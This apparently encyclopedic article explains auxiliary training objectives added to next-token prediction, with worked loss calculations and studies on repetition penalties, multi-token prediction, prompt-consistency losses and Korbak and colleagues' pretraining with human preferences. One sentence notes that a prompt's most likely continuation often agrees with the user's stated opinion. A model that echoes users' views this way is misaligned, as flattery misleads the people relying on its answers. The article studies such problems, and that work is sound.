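# Auxiliary training objectives beyond next-token prediction and their effects on language model behaviour

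## Next-token prediction and what it means to add a second objective

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and for most of that training the only objective is to predict that writing well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin this way.

A model can predict text accurately without behaving well or writing well. Researchers have therefore proposed training models on other things too, such as moral standards, aesthetic quality, human preferences, consistency between answers, or measurements taken inside the model. An auxiliary objective is anything that developers train a model to optimise in addition to prediction, or in place of part of it. Researchers who propose these objectives disagree about which stage of training to use them in, whether anyone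 can define a quality like kindness or beauty precisely enough to train on it, and whether training on one quality changes behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### Tokens, losses and stages of training

Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Instella-MoE, an open model from the chipmaker AMD, has a vocabulary of 128,896 tokens (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*). At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one.

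Training compares the probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, and so on. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 for the actual token gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39 nats. The average over those two tokens is 1.04 nats. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual token approaches zero.

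A model that spread its probability evenly over Instella-MoE's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8 nats. Training on 7.1 trillion tokens brought Instella-MoE's loss down to roughly 1.7 nats, equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 0.18.

After each batch of text, an optimiser makes a small correction to the model's parameters to lower the loss. It computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves them a little the opposite way. The model gives each token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to these scores as the prediction minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token. If the actual next token had a probability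 of 0.25, its gradient is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the correction raises its score. Every other token has a gradient equal to its own probability, so the correction lowers its score in proportion.

This long first stage is pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset or reward. For Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues used about 2.9 million worked examples, then 150,000 pairs of a stronger and a weaker answer, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score determines which kinds become more likely. Fine-tuning on worked examples keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes only the text. The answer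 pairs and the reinforcement learning introduce different objectives.

### Why an accurate predictor reproduces bad text

Suppose a context occurs many times in the training text, and writers continue it cruelly 60% of the time and kindly the other 40%. Let p be the model's probability of a cruel continuation and 1 − p its probability of a kind one. Each cruel instance raises the model's score for cruelty in proportion to 1 − p, and each kind instance lowers it in proportion to p. These corrections balance when 0.6(1 − p) = 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6. The best possible predictor therefore produces cruel continuations exactly as often as the writers did.

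The general result uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For data with distribution P and a model with distribution Q, it is the sum over all outcomes of P × ln(P/Q), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that cross-entropy equals this divergence plus a constant. The constant is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot remove, so minimising cross-entropy means matching the frequencies in the text. Zhang and Chen could check this exactly because they generated their own corpus and knew every frequency in it. A model achieved the lowest possible loss by reproducing the training frequencies, including the chance effects of which sentences were in the sample.

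The argument applies to false statements and dull writing as much as to cruelty. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds private personal details and low-quality code to the list of things that models learn to imitate.

Such material can be a small share of the whole corpus. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's model of that name, says that a classifier rated about 0.2% of the English documents as likely to be toxic. Meta kept them on purpose, partly because a model trained on such text may be easier to adapt to tasks like detecting hate speech. But a predictor matches the frequencies in each context. A text that opens as an abusive forum post usually continues as one, so the rate of abuse in that context can be 60% even if abuse is rare overall.

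Real models behave roughly as this predicts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) sampled text from five models without a prompt and found that each could be expected to produce text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 samples. GPT-1, an early model whose training text was unusually toxic, reached high scores in fewer samples than its successors.

The exact match is still an ideal, and real models miss it in several ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. The clearest case is arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Another problem is that a model is trained to add one token to genuine text, but in use it has to build on its own earlier output.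 *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how generated text becomes more random than genuine text as it gets longer.

Computer code is a more awkward exception. An ideal predictor would reproduce a bug at the rate at which it occurs in the training data, but a real model can do worse. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) took pairs of a buggy line and its correction from public Java projects and checked which version had been in the models' training data. Where only one version was present, it was more often the correction, yet the models wrote the buggy line far more often than the corrected one. This tendency was much stronger when the training data contained the bug, and only slightly weaker when it contained the correction. The finding depends on how the models are tested, since by some measures of probability the same models rated the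 corrected line as more likely.

### Adding a second term

The plainest way to train against cruelty while continuing to train for prediction is to add a term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ × L_auxiliary

The auxiliary loss is a number that is high when the model does something its developers want it to do less. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much it counts relative to the prediction loss. The auxiliary loss is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people care about, because qualities such as cruelty have no agreed formula.

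In the 60/40 context, let the auxiliary loss be simply p, the probability of the cruel continuation. Training then minimises

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p) + λp

Setting the derivative to zero gives λp² − (1 + λ)p + 0.6 = 0. For λ = 1 the solution is p = 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37. The model's probability of cruelty drops from 0.60 to 0.37, and its prediction loss rises from about 0.67 to 0.78 nats. That rise of 0.11 is the KL divergence of the new model from the data. A better optimiser would not avoid it, because any probability other than 0.60 gives a higher prediction loss.

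| Weight λ | Probability of the cruel continuation | Prediction loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.784 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.737 |

The loss curve is flat at its lowest point, so the first small move away from the data barely raises the loss, but later moves raise it a great deal. Removing the cruel continuation altogether would make the loss infinite, because the model would then assign zero probability to six in ten of the actual continuations.

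The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each training step follows the prediction gradient plus λ times the auxiliary gradient. At p = 0.60, the prediction gradient is zero and only the auxiliary term changes the model. As p falls, the prediction gradient grows in the direction opposite to the auxiliary term, and the two cancel at p = 0.37.

An auxiliary term can help with the main task rather than compete with it. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum to fine-tune models to find the best move in chess. Adding the tasks of predicting the board after a move and naming a legal move raised one model's accuracy from 0.206 to 0.226 with no additional examples of best moves. Tripling the number of those examples instead gave 0.222. The added tasks concerned the rules of chess, so learning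 them helped with the main task.

We can measure how often two objectives conflict by comparing their gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means they point more than 90 degrees apart. The paper adds that conflict alone does no harm, since following the average gradient still lowers the total loss. Conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant objective less than expected and worsens the weaker one more than expected.

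Even gradients that broadly agree can partly cancel. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients produced by differently worded prompts. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.54, which is fair agreement, but they had opposite signs on 57% of the trainable parameters in a small Llama model and 64% in a larger one. Averaging them reduced the gradient's size by roughly 18–20%.

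*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that the gradients from tokens in which a model reasons are nearly at right angles to those from tokens in which it calls an outside tool. It concludes that the combined step is a compromise that is best for neither. That is true, but the conflict is fairly mild because, to a first approximation, a small step for one objective doesn't affect the other. Combining them therefore slows progress but doesn't reverse it.

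Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this geometry in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They use gradients from a small set of general data to estimate which directions matter for general ability, then subtract from each safety gradient the part that lies along those directions. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the average gain across safety and general benchmarks rose from 34% to 43%. Some of the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that often follows safety training, therefore looks like avoidable interference. Sun and colleagues do not attribute all of it to interference, and the 60/40 example shows one reason why. The loss there comes from the objective itself, which requires a lower p, so no adjustment of the gradients can meet it and keep p at 0.60.

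Developers mostly choose the weight by trial and error. The best-documented case is the load-balancing loss in mixture-of-experts models, such as Instella-MoE. These models contain many sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. The load-balancing loss discourages the model from sending nearly everything to the same few. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) settled on a weight of 0.001, after finding that larger values interfered with the cross-entropy loss and smaller ones left the experts unevenly used. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), a commonly used weight of 0.02 caused the loss to spike early in training and recover slowly, while with a weight of zero the routing of tokens adapted much less well.

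Even at a sensible weight, an auxiliary loss slightly worsens next-token prediction. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced a balancing loss of weight 0.001 with a direct adjustment that adds nothing to the gradient. In a model with one billion parameters, this improved perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) from 9.56 to 9.50, which lowers the loss by less than 0.01 nats.

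A weight that suits one stage of training may also be wrong for another. During pretraining, Liu and colleagues relied mainly on the direct adjustment and gave a balancing loss a weight of 0.0001. They gave a separate auxiliary loss, for predicting one token further ahead, a weight of 0.3 and later 0.1. In the later stage that uses pairs of answers, where the training steps are far smaller, leaving both balancing mechanisms on changed the first-choice expert for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% when both were off. The first version of that stage, run with balancing on, produced a model less accurate than the one they started from.

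### Four places where a criterion can enter

Developers can add a criterion such as kindness through the training text, the pretraining loss, a reward applied after pretraining, or the model's internal activations.

Research groups led by Pratyush Maini and by Cameron Tice favour changing the training text by removing, rewriting or adding documents, and leaving the loss unchanged. In the worked example, this changes the 60% itself, so that the kinder model also predicts the training text more accurately.

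Korbak and colleagues favour changing the pretraining loss. They object to filtering because it removes text the model could learn from, and they want the model to train on bad text without learning to generate it.

For the third route, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) makes an early case for models that learn human preferences and can then supply a reward after pretraining. A reward model scores text for some quality so that developers can use the score in training. It often learns from people's choices between two answers. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, found that learning to rank answers worked much better than imitating good ones when quality came in degrees, and about equally well when answers could only pass or fail. They wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, qualities they call subtle and ambiguous.

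Training on a reward no longer aims to match the frequencies in any text, though it usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Xie and colleagues show one effect of this in a four-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.163. Further fine-tuning with cross-entropy cut the gap to 0.034, whereas more training on rewards or preferences made the model's confidence less reliable.

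The interpretability company Goodfire favours using internal activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The basic tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the truth of a claim, from those numbers. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that activations carry signals of whether a statement is accurate. A probe can therefore supply a training signal about a false statement even when nothing in the wording shows that it is false.

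## Extra objectives meant to make a better predictor

Engineers add many auxiliary losses for reasons unrelated to morals or taste, such as to stop a model from repeating itself, to help it learn more from the same text, or to make the finished model run faster. Developers test such a loss as they would any other part of the training recipe, by training a model with it and without it, and keep it if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

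These losses are a useful test case for more ambitious ones because researchers can measure their targets, such as repetition, directly. If a model can meet such a target without improving in the way developers wanted, a loss for something hard to measure, such as kindness, could fail in the same way, and the failure could be harder to catch.

### Penalising repetition

Early large language models often repeated the same words or phrases over and over. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue passages by always choosing the most probable next word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. After a passage about the languages in a song, the model wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. GPT-2, a much larger model trained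 on more text, had the same problem.

Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a term that lowers the probability of chosen unwanted tokens, which they call negative candidates. The loss at each position is

loss = −ln p(actual next token) − α × Σ ln(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the negative candidates c, and α is its weight, like λ in the weighted sum of losses. A candidate with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 nats to the sum, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.9 adds 2.30. The penalty therefore falls mainly on tokens the model was likely to produce.

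Welleck and colleagues targeted repetition by using every word already in the passage as a negative candidate, except the actual next word. The exception matters because people often repeat words. In the study's Wikipedia text, 49% of next words had already appeared in the preceding 128 words. The list needs no human labels, and training on it also makes the model less likely to produce common words, which models of the time overused. The formula isn't specific to repetition, and Korbak and colleagues later applied it to offensive text.

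The penalty cut duplicates from 44% to 28% but raised perplexity from 25.64 to 26.91, a loss increase of about 0.05 nats. Applying the penalty to the model's own writing brought a much bigger improvement. The model continues a passage for 100 words, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a repeated sequence. After 1,500 updates, about half of which used this method, duplicates fell to 6% in the model already trained with the penalty. The same treatment brought an ordinary model down to 14% without raising its perplexity. This makes sense because genuine text contains almost no loops, so a model trained only on genuine text is never corrected for being in one.

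Crowdworkers preferred text from the model with both penalties to the ordinary model's text in 82% of comparisons. But the ordinary model's text can also be improved without further training, by choosing each word at random from the more probable ones. Crowdworkers preferred the penalised model to this alternative in only 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant, although a smaller group of language researchers preferred the penalised model in 83%. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined the penalty with reinforcement learning.

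### Predicting more than one token ahead

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several later tokens at each position as well as the next one:

L = L₁ + λ × (L₂ + L₃ + … + Lₖ₊₁) / k

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict k extra tokens beyond the next one, with a cross-entropy loss for each. Small added modules called heads make the extra predictions from the model's internal state, so their gradients also change the main body of the network. Researchers hope this will teach the model to plan. Ordinary training can reward a model for getting the next few words right even when they don't lead to a useful result, a particular problem in mathematics and code.

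The idea of training a model to predict several future tokens at once dates from at least 2018. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Idrissi and colleagues (2024) brought it to large language models, where it helped most with code. The gains in summarising text were small and shrank with more training. After 200 billion tokens of training, predicting two tokens instead of one added 0.70 points to a baseline of 33.8 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. After 500 billion tokens, it added 0.39 points.

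Multi-token prediction is now common. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it, and Instella-MoE also has a loss for predicting one token further ahead. This popularity is weaker evidence of better learning than it may seem, because much of the method's appeal is speed. The extra heads can draft several tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. In Teoh's largest model, this made generation about 1.7 times as fast. *AdaMTP* (2026) distinguishes this use from methods that use the extra predictions only as a training objective, which don't speed up generation. A developer who wants speed may be satisfied if quality stays the same, and *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports faster generation with "comparable" performance from the main head.

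Teoh's experiments on quality compare models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on the same text, with three extra tokens and a weight of 1. "Soft-MTP" is Teoh's variant. For the mathematics and code tests, Teoh removed the extra heads and fine-tuned each model on next-token prediction alone.

| Measure | Next token only | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
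| Average accuracy, eight general tests (%) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| HumanEval, code, 64 attempts (%) | 39.0 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 47.7 | 48.6 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics (%) | 24.8 | 23.2 | 25.0 |

Standard multi-token prediction made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token, by about 0.03 nats. The benefits were modest. The model solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems, and its score rose on one mathematics test and fell on the other. Next-token prediction worsened more in smaller models, by about 0.05 nats at 167 million parameters, which fits the statement in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) that the method has limited benefit for smaller models.

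Teoh traces much of the cost to one part of the gradient. Suppose an extra head gives the actual token a probability of 0.10. One step later, with the intervening token now visible, the model's ordinary prediction gives it 0.40. The gradient on that token's score is the prediction minus the outcome, or 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, and it splits into two pieces:

(0.10 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 1) = −0.30 − 0.60

The −0.30 moves the early guess towards the better-informed one. The −0.60 reflects what even the better-informed prediction missed, much of which is chance. In Teoh's measurements, this noisy piece made up about 80% of the gradient that the extra heads sent into the main network. A step along it raised the next-token loss, while a step along the other piece lowered it. Soft-MTP removes the noisy piece from the main network's gradient, and recovered nearly half of the lost perplexity. Much of the apparent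 conflict between the two objectives therefore came from how developers had implemented the loss.

### Foresight and immediate accuracy

The rest of the conflict seems to be real, and it depends on which layers the extra objective acts on. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) cut a network into consecutive blocks of layers and gave each block its own loss, with no gradient passing between blocks. This design, called greedy local learning, is meant to spread training across computers with weak connections between them. It also lets researchers measure how well each block predicts.

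In one run of a 125-million-parameter model with four blocks, the lower three blocks trained on a mixture of the next token and the one after it. The weight on the later token fell from block to block.

| Block | Weight on second token | Next-token loss (nats) | Second-token loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.087 | 4.588 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.929 | 4.500 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.858 | 4.518 |

The next-token loss improved from 3.087 in block 1 to 2.858 in block 3 as the weight on the second token fell. The three blocks are successive parts of one network, so block 3 also had more layers beneath it. Depth probably explains only a little of the improvement, because the later blocks barely improved on block 1 when every block trained on the next token alone. The second-token loss hardly changed across the blocks, so the heavy weight on the second token in block 1 had little visible benefit for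 predicting that token there.

The final model's loss is a better test of whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. At 400 million parameters, the four-block model trained with next-token losses throughout had a final loss 0.075 nats higher than an ordinary network's. Adding the second token at block 1 alone narrowed the gap to 0.062, but adding it at all three lower blocks widened it to 0.086. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.0025 nats. Moon and colleagues suggest that early layers can give up some accuracy to keep information about future tokens because many later layers can still use it, while near the output too few layers remain to make up for the lost accuracy. If so, a single weight for the whole network is a crude way to set this trade-off. However, they tested only one run of each design and no model above 400 million parameters.

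In another experiment, Moon and colleagues replaced a block's prediction loss with a contrastive loss, which required the block to pick out its own future internal state from a set of alternatives. The block learned to encode each token's position in the text, which was enough to find the match. Its contrastive loss fell to 0.28 nats, compared with 8.3 for random guessing. But the full model's next-token loss was 7.33, compared with 2.77 for an ordinary network, so it had learned almost nothing about language. This is the clearest example here of a model meeting its auxiliary objective without learning what the objective was meant to teach. Moon and colleagues then blocked the position shortcut and restored a next-token loss alongside the contrastive one. The block combined position with clues about which document the text came from, and the model still performed much worse than one trained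 without the contrastive loss.

### Consistency across prompt wordings

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* tested two losses designed to prevent this and compared them with the simpler approach of fine-tuning on many wordings.

PPCL, short for prompt perturbation consistency learning, penalises differences between the model's answers to two wordings of a question:

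L = λ₁ × L_original + λ₂ × L_reworded + λ₃ × JS

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy losses. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean KL divergence of the two answer distributions from their average. If one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10 nats. It is zero whenever the two distributions match, even if both answers are wrong, so only the first two terms train the model to answer correctly.

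CoIN, or contrastive instruction tuning, works on internal activations. It penalises the model when its internal state for one wording of a question is not clearly closer to its state for another wording than to its states for different questions:

L_CoIN = −ln [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between two wordings of the same question, and each s₋ is the similarity to a different question. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences. With two values of s₋, the loss is 1.10 nats if all the similarities are equal and 0.24 if s₊ is 0.1 higher than both.

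*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, gives the fullest definitions. Sadrieh was also lead author of *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, and that paper's other author co-supervised the thesis. The two works share code, models and datasets, so they count as one body of evidence.

The researchers trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from kinds of task not used in training. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with a reference answer. The table gives the scores under the worst wording for each test dataset.

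| Training method | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.458 |
| Many wordings, one per batch | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.316 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.530 |

PPCL and CoIN also train on many wordings, so the fair comparison is with the two rows above them. On the small models, using one wording per batch clearly beat both losses. Results on the larger models were mixed. CoIN had the best worst-case score on the larger Llama and the highest average across wordings on the larger Qwen (0.673, compared with 0.668 for shuffling). The two works differ on the best way to vary the data. The thesis, which trained most methods on a smaller set of wordings, recommends shuffling, while the paper finds that one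 wording per batch gives the most reliable worst-case gains. Both conclude that the extra losses rarely justify their complexity.

The researchers then checked whether each loss had achieved its own target. CoIN's had when measured after the model had read both a question and its answer. At that point, wordings of the same question were more similar to each other than different questions were, by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. But CoIN applies its loss at the end of the correct answer, which the model does not have when someone asks it a question. At the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, CoIN's advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llama models.

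PPCL worked on the kinds of task used in training but did not transfer to unfamiliar ones. On the smaller Llama, it reduced the divergence between wordings to 0.024 on familiar tasks. Shuffled wordings alone had already reduced it from 0.109 to 0.032, which left little room for improvement. On unfamiliar tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, the highest of any method.

Better tuning might help, since the researchers took CoIN's weight from its original paper and tuned PPCL's only on the two small models. But both losses visibly changed the quantities they penalised, so weak settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. No method came close to eliminating the gap between the best and worst wordings, which remained at 40–57% of performance.

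### Asking about a fact much later

The case for extra losses looks stronger when ordinary text provides little training signal for a skill. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) studies models that store what they read in a compact memory and keep updating it. Suppose a character in a story puts a key in the pantry and later moves it to the bedroom. If nothing in the next few thousand words depends on the key, next-token prediction hardly trains the model to remember where it is.

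Kim and Kothari generated event logs from a text-based game, let at least several thousand tokens pass after the relevant fact, and then asked about it. They added the loss on the answers to the loss on the events:

L = α × L_events + β × L_answers

Each question goes on a temporary branch that is discarded after scoring, so the answer never enters the main text. Some questions test whether the model has kept a fact, and others whether it has replaced an old fact with a new one. For one model, DeltaNet, the gradient from the answers was 12 to 16 times the size of the gradient from the events. The weight on the answers, β, was therefore set to about 0.016, so that they would initially contribute no more than a quarter as much as the events.

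They then tested the models on BABILong, a set of simple reasoning problems hidden in long texts, and on RULER tasks that require finding one planted fact.

| Model | BABILong, events only (%) | BABILong, with questions (%) | RULER, events only (%) | RULER, with questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT | 25.6 | 31.1 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| DeltaNet | 21.2 | 22.5 | 80.2 | 83.5 |
| RWKV-7 | 22.6 | 27.2 | 68.8 | 75.8 |

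All six scores rose, though DeltaNet's gain on BABILong could be due to chance. Some other abilities got worse. In 4,000-token texts, DeltaNet's score for retrieving several values at once fell from 20.0% to 14.5%, while its score for finding the most frequent words rose from 16.0% to 27.3%. Each result comes from a single training run.

It is also unclear whether the delay caused the effect. Kim and Kothari report mixed results from varying the timing of the questions, and note that training on short answers teaches a model how to format an answer and when to stop. The comparison models were trained without any questions. A stricter test would train them on the same questions and answers, presented as ordinary text.

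### When an extra loss has done better than better data

The chess experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. Tasks about the rules helped slightly more than the same number of extra best-move examples. The content of the added task mattered, since counting pieces or rearranging the text of the board helped less reliably. The gain could also be limited to the board format used in training. The accuracy of one model trained on a compact notation rose from 0.172 to 0.185 in that notation but fell from 0.152 to 0.077 on board diagrams.

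In both the chess and the delayed-question experiments, the extra loss is ordinary cross-entropy on new examples. The gain may therefore have come from the new information in those examples, with the separate loss term mainly controlling how heavily it was weighted. Better data can also produce large gains without a new loss term. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training a seven-billion-parameter model on 36 documents, keeping the number of tokens about them constant. Accuracy on questions that required inference was 41.7% when the documents were paraphrased and 50.9% when they were rewritten as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. The study did not compare this rewriting with an extra loss, but any proposed loss would need to outperform it.

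The prompt-wording losses failed that kind of comparison because training on varied wordings already gave models most of the benefit the losses were meant to add. Extra losses have done better when models could not easily learn the same thing from the available text. For instance, human writing contains almost no examples of a model stuck in a loop, and a list of best chess moves does not show which moves are legal.

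## The case for putting human preferences into the pretraining objective

Most developers pretrain a model on text of very mixed quality and correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues think this is the wrong order. The model spends nearly all of its training learning to imitate this text, including insults, leaked addresses and careless code, and then has to unlearn the bad parts. In a blog post about their work, they propose the Fresh Start Hypothesis, the idea that a model can learn good habits more easily than it can unlearn bad ones.

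"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" argues that the usual ways to stop a model from producing bad text all have drawbacks. Safety filters on a finished model's output miss a lot of bad text. Fine-tuning has to overcome the model's resistance to forgetting its training data, which earlier studies found to be stronger in larger models. Deleting all the bad text before training makes the model less capable, and can also make it less robust and more biased. The paper therefore proposes keeping the bad text in pretraining but giving the model a signal about which text is bad.

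Proponents also argue that prediction is a poor standard for behaviour, because the most likely continuation of a prompt is often not the best one. If a prompt contains the user's opinion, for example, the most likely continuation often agrees with it, and this problem can get worse as the model gets better at prediction.

Korbak and colleagues admit they lack strong evidence for the Fresh Start Hypothesis. They say it is unclear whether models would still resist forgetting if training directly rewarded it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives the hypothesis some indirect support. It compared training a model on the next stage's data with training a later-stage model on the earlier stage's data. Going back gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset tested. This suggests that early training has effects that later training doesn't fully remove, though the experiment did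 not include preferences in the early stage.

### The founding experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained a series of models from scratch, each with the 124-million-parameter architecture of the smallest GPT-2. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount a standard scaling rule gives for that size. The models differed in their training objective and in which of three criteria the objective used.

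| Criterion | Training text | Score of each sentence or line |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public corpus | Minus the probability of toxicity, according to a comment classifier called Detoxify |
| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Minus the number of items per character, such as emails and phone numbers, found by a detector called Scrubadub |
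| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | Minus the number of violations per character of PEP8, Python's style guide |

The best possible score is therefore zero. The researchers tested each finished model by having it write 4,096 short passages without a prompt and running the same scorer on them. They called the negated average the misalignment score, so lower is better. As a rough measure of general ability, they used the KL divergence between the model and GPT-3, a much larger model. In the Python experiments, they replaced GPT-3 with Codex, a model for code.

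### Five ways to use a score

Let x be a document made up of segments x¹, x² and so on, which are sentences or lines of code, and let R be the score. Filtering trains only on documents with an average score above a threshold t:

loss(x) = −ln p(x) if the average of R is above t, and 0 otherwise

Korbak and colleagues kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and trained on them four times, so that the total number of tokens stayed the same.

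Conditional training keeps all the text and puts a marker c before each segment. The marker means "good" if the segment's score reaches the threshold and "bad" if it doesn't:

loss(x) = −ln p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …)

The thresholds tended to be strict, with only about 5% of sentences marked as good. To use the finished model, its developers start the text with the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training.

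In the earlier example, where writers continue a passage cruelly 60% of the time, a model trained with accurate markers would learn that cruel continuations follow "bad" and kind ones follow "good". Starting with "good" would reduce the probability of cruelty to zero without making prediction worse, whereas a penalty with a weight of 1 raised the loss by 0.11 nats and still left cruelty at 37%. Scoring mistakes would limit this benefit. If the scorer marked one in ten cruel continuations as good, cruel text would make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%, of what follows "good".

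Unlikelihood training predicts the good segments as usual and applies Welleck and colleagues' penalty to every token in the bad ones.

Reward-weighted regression trains on every segment but gives the better ones more weight:

loss(x) = −Σ exp(R(xⁱ)/β) × ln p(xⁱ | earlier segments)

The constant β sets how quickly the weight falls as the score gets worse. With β = 0.5, a passage that scores 0 has a weight of 1, and one that scores −0.9 has a weight of exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. If the kind continuations in the 60/40 example scored 0 and the cruel ones scored −0.9, the best predictor's probability of cruelty would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. Deleting five out of every six cruel passages would have the same effect.

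Korbak and colleagues used much gentler weights, which worked best of the settings they tried. For toxicity they set β to 1, so even the worst possible sentence kept 37% of its weight. For personal information β was 10. A 50-character sentence with one item of personal information scores −0.02, which gives it a weight of 0.998, almost the same as in ordinary prediction.

Advantage-weighted regression compares each segment's score with what the model expected. At each token the model makes an estimate, V, of the score that the segment will receive, and the advantage A is R − V:

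loss(x) = −α × Σ exp(A/β) × ln p(token) + (1 − α) × Σ (V − R)²

The second sum trains the estimate, and α balances the two sums. Suppose β is 1 and a sentence scores −0.5. If the model's estimate was −0.9, the sentence's weight is exp(0.4), or 1.49. If the estimate was 0, the weight is 0.61. Oddly, a fairly rude reply in a vicious thread can count for more than a polite sentence in a polite article, which has a weight of about 1.

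### What the five methods achieved

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score about 13-fold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the score was still falling when training ended. On toxicity, it had the best score of the five methods and diverged least from GPT-3. Across all three criteria, it was also the only method that no other method beat on both score and divergence at once.

The two weighting methods improved the scores only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on personal information or Python style.

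Filtering was the exception to conditional training's success, producing the fewest violations of Python style. It also did best on HumanEval, which tests whether code works, and was the only method to match ordinary training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Yet it had the largest divergence from the reference model on both Python style and personal information. This divergence is evidently a poor guide to some abilities, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3.

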